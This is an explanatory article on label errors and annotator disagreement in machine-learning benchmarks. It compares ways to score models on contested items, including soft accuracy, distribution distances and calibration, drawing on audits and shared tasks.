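Northcutt and colleagues estimated that, on average, at least 3.3 per cent of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong. The estimated rate ranged from 0.15 per cent for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.1 per cent for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches. The IMDB and Amazon review sets had estimated rates of 2.9 and 3.9 per cent.

These figures include disagreement as well as error, because any label without majority support counted as wrong. Of the 2,916 such labels in ImageNet, the reviewers agreed on a replacement for only 1,428, or 2.9 per cent of the test set. They judged both the stored label and the suggested one correct for 597 images and neither correct for 293, and they reached no majority on the other 598.

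Correcting the labels left the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models largely unchanged, but reversed it on the 1,428 images whose labels were corrected. On those images, NASNet, a large model, ranked first against the original labels and 29th against the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more of the systematic errors in the labels. They calculate that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on the whole test if mislabelled images made up about 9 per cent of it.

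Two features of the test exaggerate this reversal. First, a model that repeats a wrong label cannot also match its correction, so a model near the top of one list will tend to fall on the other. Second, the test used ResNet-50's predictions to identify suspicious labels and suggest replacements. This favours models that make similar predictions, and may help explain why ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th place to second.

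Label errors change rankings more easily when models have similar accuracies. The ImageNet models' accuracies spanned more than 20 percentage points, so errors in 3 per cent of the labels could not reorder them much. Current language models often differ by only a point or two on older benchmarks. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place after a single benchmark was revised.

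A higher score after relabelling does not always mean that the old labels were wrong. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) had about six crowd workers relabel each image in part of MNIST. The most popular label differed from the original on about 3 per cent of the images. The same models' accuracy against the new labels was about 3 percentage points higher on the images that people disagreed about, and unchanged on the unanimous ones.

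Pavlovic and colleagues attribute the difference to label noise in the test set. But the original MNIST labels come from the writing process, so they normally record the digit the writer meant. If someone meant to write a 4 and most readers see a 9, the new label, "9", is easier to predict from the image, but "4" is still a correct label for what the person wrote.

### Wrong answers and bad questions

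Audits of language model benchmarks have found many more badly posed questions than wrong answers. In the most detailed audit, *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked samples from 15 benchmarks on which models already scored highly. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected it by hand if any model's answer differed from the stored one. They corrected wrong answers to sound questions and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete.

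| Benchmark | Task | Questions sampled | Badly posed | Wrong stored answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 300 | 26 | 1 |
| SVAMP | Short word problems | 300 | 27 | 3 |
| TabFact | Checking claims against tables | 200 | 27 | 3 |
| SQuAD2.0 | Reading comprehension | 250 | 66 | 6 |
| HotpotQA | Reading comprehension | 250 | 86 | 4 |
| DROP | Reading comprehension | 250 | 41 | 6 |

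Vendrow and colleagues report counts of both badly posed questions and wrong answers for 14 benchmarks. Of the 3,062 questions in these benchmarks, 310 were badly posed and 26 had a wrong answer. Not all of the 310 were ambiguous. One GSM8K problem first mentions ten cattle stalls and later twenty. In SQuAD2.0, crowd workers deliberately wrote some questions that the passage could not answer, which produced nonsense such as "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" Most of the flawed reading comprehension questions were so open that nobody could list every acceptable answer.

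On most of the 15 benchmarks, these faults accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures, but the rest were real mistakes. For example, most of the models tested misread a sentence saying that stirring coffee with a pen was a bad idea "because it got full of ink". They took "it" to mean the pen rather than the coffee. When a question asked which of two events came second, several models named the first event over 85 per cent of the time. The models date from January 2025, so newer ones may not fail in these ways, but the audit shows that even when a model scores 95 per cent, real mistakes can be hidden among the bad questions.

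The method probably misses some ambiguous questions because, as Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge, nobody inspects a question if every model chooses the stored answer. They expected models to disagree when a question is badly written, but on NLI such disagreement is a poor predictor of what people find ambiguous. Mickus and colleagues measured how much the answers of several small BERT-type models varied on each ChaosNLI item. The correlation with the variation among people's answers was 0.28 on SNLI items and practically zero on MNLI items. For larger models, with about a billion parameters, it was 0.22 on SNLI and 0.16 on MNLI. All of these models are much weaker than the ones in the audit, but a search that relies on disagreement among models clearly needs to be checked against disagreement among people.

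Newer audits cover more benchmarks but distinguish less clearly between types of fault. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used an AI agent to examine 168 benchmarks and found critical problems in about a quarter of the tasks. These included ambiguous task design, wrong answers and faulty software environments. OpenAI estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, are broken. A programming task can be broken without being ambiguous, so neither figure measures how often people would disagree about the answer.

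Automatic scoring also marks some correct answers wrong. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* summary separates ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys from grading faults, such as a program that rejects "$4.00" because the stored answer is "4". Better annotation would not fix a grading fault like this. An ambiguous question needs rewriting or a second accepted answer, and a wrong key needs correcting.

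### Dropping items or accepting more answers

Removing contested items raises the highest accuracy a model can reach and makes each remaining failure easier to interpret. This suits Vendrow and colleagues, who wanted to know whether models ever fail on questions with a clear answer. It is less suitable for testing a system that has to deal with whatever people write because, as with discarding contested tweets, it leaves out inputs the system will have to handle.

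Another option is to accept every defensible answer. Vendrow and colleagues did this for reading comprehension, adding valid answers by hand. A model is then not penalised for choosing a legitimate minority reading, but somebody has to decide which readings are legitimate, and random guesses are more often marked correct. After reviewing their own work, the VariErr annotators still supported an average of 1.50 of the three possible labels per item. If all of these labels counted as correct, a model that guessed at random would score 50 per cent instead of 33.

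Accepting several answers also hides whether a model's predictions reflect an item's ambiguity. On the parachute item, where 100 annotators split evenly between two labels, a model that assigns all its probability to entailment would get the same full score as one that assigns half to each label.

### Reporting scores by agreement

A benchmark can keep its contested items and report results on them separately, as Nie and colleagues did with ChaosNLI. A single average hides how much worse models do on items where people disagree, and it can also hide differences between models.

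For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of the relevant dialect judged whether each comment was sexist. All the models made more mistakes on comments that the annotators disagreed about. GPT-5.6 Terra and smaller models trained on the data had fairly similar F1 scores but made opposite kinds of mistake. GPT-5.6 Terra often labelled religious advice about modest dress as sexist when the majority did not, while the smaller models missed implicit sexism. The F1 scores do not show this difference, which a moderator would need to know about when choosing between the models.

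With only three annotators, though, whether a comment counts as unanimous or contested depends partly on chance. If 80 per cent of people would call a comment sexist, three randomly chosen annotators will all agree 52 per cent of the time, so the comment is about equally likely to fall into either group.

In *Rethinking Ground Truth*, Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025) chose how to score models question by question rather than item by item. Their annotators answered five questions about each of 300 TikTok posts. The researchers scored models against the majority answer on questions with high agreement, such as whether a post was political, and against the distribution of votes on questions with low agreement, such as whether a post was intolerant. In the Gemma family, the 12-billion-parameter model usually matched the distribution better than the 27-billion-parameter one. The researchers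 conclude that medium-sized models often capture disagreement better than large ones, but the evidence for a general effect of size is weak, because the largest Qwen model did best in its family in four of six comparisons.

Kang and Mussmann combine all the items in one score but give contested ones less weight. Their normalised excess cost uses the same weights, based on the annotators' margin, that they tried in training:

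normalised excess cost = total weight of the items the model gets wrong / total weight of all items

Suppose ten people vote on each of 100 comments, and they all agree on 80 and split six to four on the other 20. Each unanimous comment has a weight of 2.40 and each split comment has a weight of 0.34. A model that gets five comments wrong has an unweighted error rate of 5 per cent, whichever five they are. Its weighted error rate is 0.8 per cent if all five are split comments and 6.0 per cent if all five are unanimous.

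On a large set of comments labelled for toxicity, a simple classifier based on word frequencies had an error rate of 5.3 per cent but an excess cost of only 1.8 per cent. A fine-tuned RoBERTa model reduced the error rate to 4.7 per cent, but its excess cost was also 1.8 per cent. RoBERTa's advantage therefore seems to lie almost entirely in comments that people disagreed about, where higher accuracy is least meaningful.

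This measure assumes that a split vote makes a mistake less serious. That is reasonable if both answers are defensible. But if careless annotators split over a clear threat, the measure barely penalizes a model that misses it.

### Comparing distributions

Plank argues that evaluation should go beyond accuracy and compare a model's probabilities with the distribution of people's labels. Different ways of making this comparison can lead to different conclusions. A ChaosNLI example in Plank (2024), *From Human Label Variation and Model Uncertainty to Error Detection (and Back)?*, illustrates the differences. The premise describes a woman holding a child, and the hypothesis is that she is asleep at home. Of 100 annotators, 1 chose entailment, 53 neutral and 46 contradiction.

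If p is the share of people who chose a label and q is the model's probability for it, two of the main measures are

soft accuracy = Σ min(pₖ, qₖ)

Manhattan distance = Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

Soft accuracy is the overlap of the two distributions, so 1 is a perfect score. For Manhattan distance, as for KL divergence, a perfect score is 0. The table applies all three measures to three invented models, with KL divergence in nats:

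| Model | Entailment, neutral, contradiction | Top answer | Soft accuracy | Manhattan distance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10%, 40%, 50% | Wrong | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Confident | 1%, 98%, 1% | Right | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1.44 |
| Uninformed | 33%, 33%, 33% | Tie | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.36 |

For the cautious model, the overlap is 0.01 + 0.40 + 0.46 = 0.87. Its probabilities are by far the closest to the votes, but accuracy counts it as wrong because it gives contradiction a slightly higher probability. The confident model counts as correct even though it gives almost no probability to an answer that 46 people chose.

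The uninformed model beats the confident one on every distribution measure without using the sentences. It would do badly on clear items, so an evaluation that uses these measures needs to include clear items as well as contested ones. Reporting ordinary accuracy alongside them also helps show whether a model has learned anything beyond avoiding confident predictions.

Soft accuracy always equals 1 minus half the Manhattan distance, so the two rank models identically. KL divergence treats small probabilities differently. A model that predicts 0, 53 and 47 per cent has a soft accuracy of 0.99, but its KL divergence is infinite because one person chose the label to which the model gave zero probability.

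For labels on a scale, a measure should also account for how far apart the labels are. Suppose half the annotators call a tweet negative and half call it neutral. One model predicts neutral with certainty, and another divides its probability equally between neutral and positive. Both predictions are a Manhattan distance of 1 from the annotators' labels. Wasserstein distance multiplies the probability that has to move by the number of steps it moves, so the first model's distance is 0.5 and the second's is 1.

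### What the shared tasks found

The Learning with Disagreements competitions, which began in 2021, have tested such measures on real systems. The first edition combined six datasets of text and images and scored systems by cross-entropy. More than 100 teams downloaded the data but few took part in the evaluation, possibly because the organisers' baselines were hard to beat. The 2023 edition used only text and focused on subjective judgements, such as whether a text is misogynistic or offensive. It scored systems by F1 as well as cross-entropy and drew 30 teams.

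The 2025 edition, described by Leonardelli and colleagues, replaced both measures with Manhattan distance for irony and NLI, and Wasserstein distance for sarcasm and paraphrase, which annotators had rated on scales. The organisers cite a 2024 study that found cross-entropy counterintuitive in several ways. One problem is that even a perfect prediction has a loss above zero on contested items. Correctly predicting an even split between two labels gives a loss of 0.69, which looks worse than the 0.36 for giving only 70 per cent probability to the right label on a unanimous item.

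In a separate task, systems had to predict each annotator's own label. The same three systems did best overall in both tasks, and all three derived their label distributions from predictions about individual annotators. Predicting individual labels was much harder when there were many annotators. On the irony data, which came from 506 annotators, always choosing the most common label gave an error rate of 31.6 per cent, and only the winning system did significantly better, at 28.9 per cent.

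The choice of measure can change which system wins. Bazaid and Zubiaga report that in a 2023 competition on sexism in English and Spanish tweets, the team that ranked first against single labels came 14th to 16th when the organisers compared label distributions. That is a larger change than Northcutt and colleagues found after correcting ImageNet.

It also matters whether a system was trained to optimise the measure used to score it. One team in the 2025 competition trained its system to minimise Manhattan distance directly and tied for first place on irony. This is legitimate, but it makes the result weak evidence that the system understands irony better than its rivals.

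Two studies from 2026 suggest that training on soft labels can improve a model's match to the distribution of annotators' judgements but make other results worse. Bazaid and Zubiaga found that models trained on soft labels matched annotators more closely on contested comments but less closely on unanimous ones. *Evaluation protocols for historical script classification* (2026) compared soft and single labels on images of manuscripts. On pages in transitional scripts, soft labels reduced the model's divergence from the experts' judgements from 0.386 to about 0.27. However, the model's top answer was right on 24 to 28 per cent of these pages, compared with 44 per cent after training on single labels.

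The loss of accuracy in the manuscript study may be due to chance, since the difference for one of the soft-label methods had a p-value of 0.19. The paper also notes that comparing divergence favours soft-label training from the start. Neither study is a reason to abandon soft labels, but both show why a single measure is not enough.

### Small panels and shared mistakes

Distribution measures also have a ceiling, because a small number of votes gives an imprecise estimate of how people split. If people split 60/40 and only five of them vote, a model that predicts 60/40 exactly has an expected soft accuracy of only 0.83 and an expected Manhattan distance of 0.33. With 100 votes, its expected soft accuracy rises to 0.96.

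The irony data in the 2025 competition had about five votes per item. The winning system's Manhattan distance was 0.422, compared with 0.518 for always predicting the most common distribution. Much of the remaining distance may come from having so few votes per item rather than from the system's mistakes.

With very few votes, soft accuracy can give the worse model a higher score. If each 60/40 item has only one vote, a model that predicts the true split has an expected soft accuracy of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, while a model that puts all its probability on the more popular label gets 0.60. Cross-entropy avoids this problem because its expected value is lowest at the true split, however few people vote. When the competitions moved away from cross-entropy, they solved one problem but made their results depend more on how many people vote on each item.

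Collecting more votes does not correct for annotators' mistakes. Suppose an item has one correct answer and 8 per cent of annotators miss it, roughly the rate on ChaosNLI's easy check items. A model that is certain of the correct answer gets a soft accuracy of 0.92, while one that gives 8 per cent of its probability to the annotators' wrong answers gets 1. If every item is like this, the model that best reproduces the annotators' mistakes scores highest. Removing labels that annotators withdraw on review, as in VariErr, would reduce this problem.

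### Why ordinary calibration misleads

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence, about 80 per cent should be correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups a model's answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps.

In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) showed that measuring calibration against the majority label fails on contested items. They imagined an oracle that predicts exactly how people's votes are distributed. On items where people split 60/40, it gives the majority label 60 per cent. Its top answer always matches the majority, so it is 100 per cent accurate but only 60 per cent confident, and the gap counts as an error.

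They tested this on the SNLI items in ChaosNLI. The oracle had a calibration error of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of a RoBERTa model that was right only 74 per cent of the time. To reduce its calibration error, the oracle would have to become more confident than people's votes justify.

The oracle appears miscalibrated because the test treats the majority vote as the truth. If the test instead compared each prediction with one randomly chosen vote, the oracle would be perfectly calibrated, and its 60 per cent predictions would be right 60 per cent of the time. But this comparison requires individual votes, which most benchmarks do not store.

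Baan and colleagues instead measure the total variation distance between the model's probabilities and the votes on each item. This is half the Manhattan distance, or 1 minus soft accuracy. They used it to examine temperature scaling, a common correction that makes a model less confident by dividing its raw scores by a constant. Temperature scaling reduced RoBERTa's calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance from people's votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The correction produced fewer very bad predictions, but also fewer nearly perfect ones, because it lowered the model's confidence on clear items as well.

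To see what a good result would look like, Baan and colleagues also built two artificial classifiers, each of which used 20 of the 100 votes per item as its prediction. The two had almost the same spread of errors, while RoBERTa's errors were often much larger, with or without temperature scaling. Few datasets have enough votes for this comparison, so Baan and colleagues recommend that new datasets include several annotations per item, at least for a small test set.
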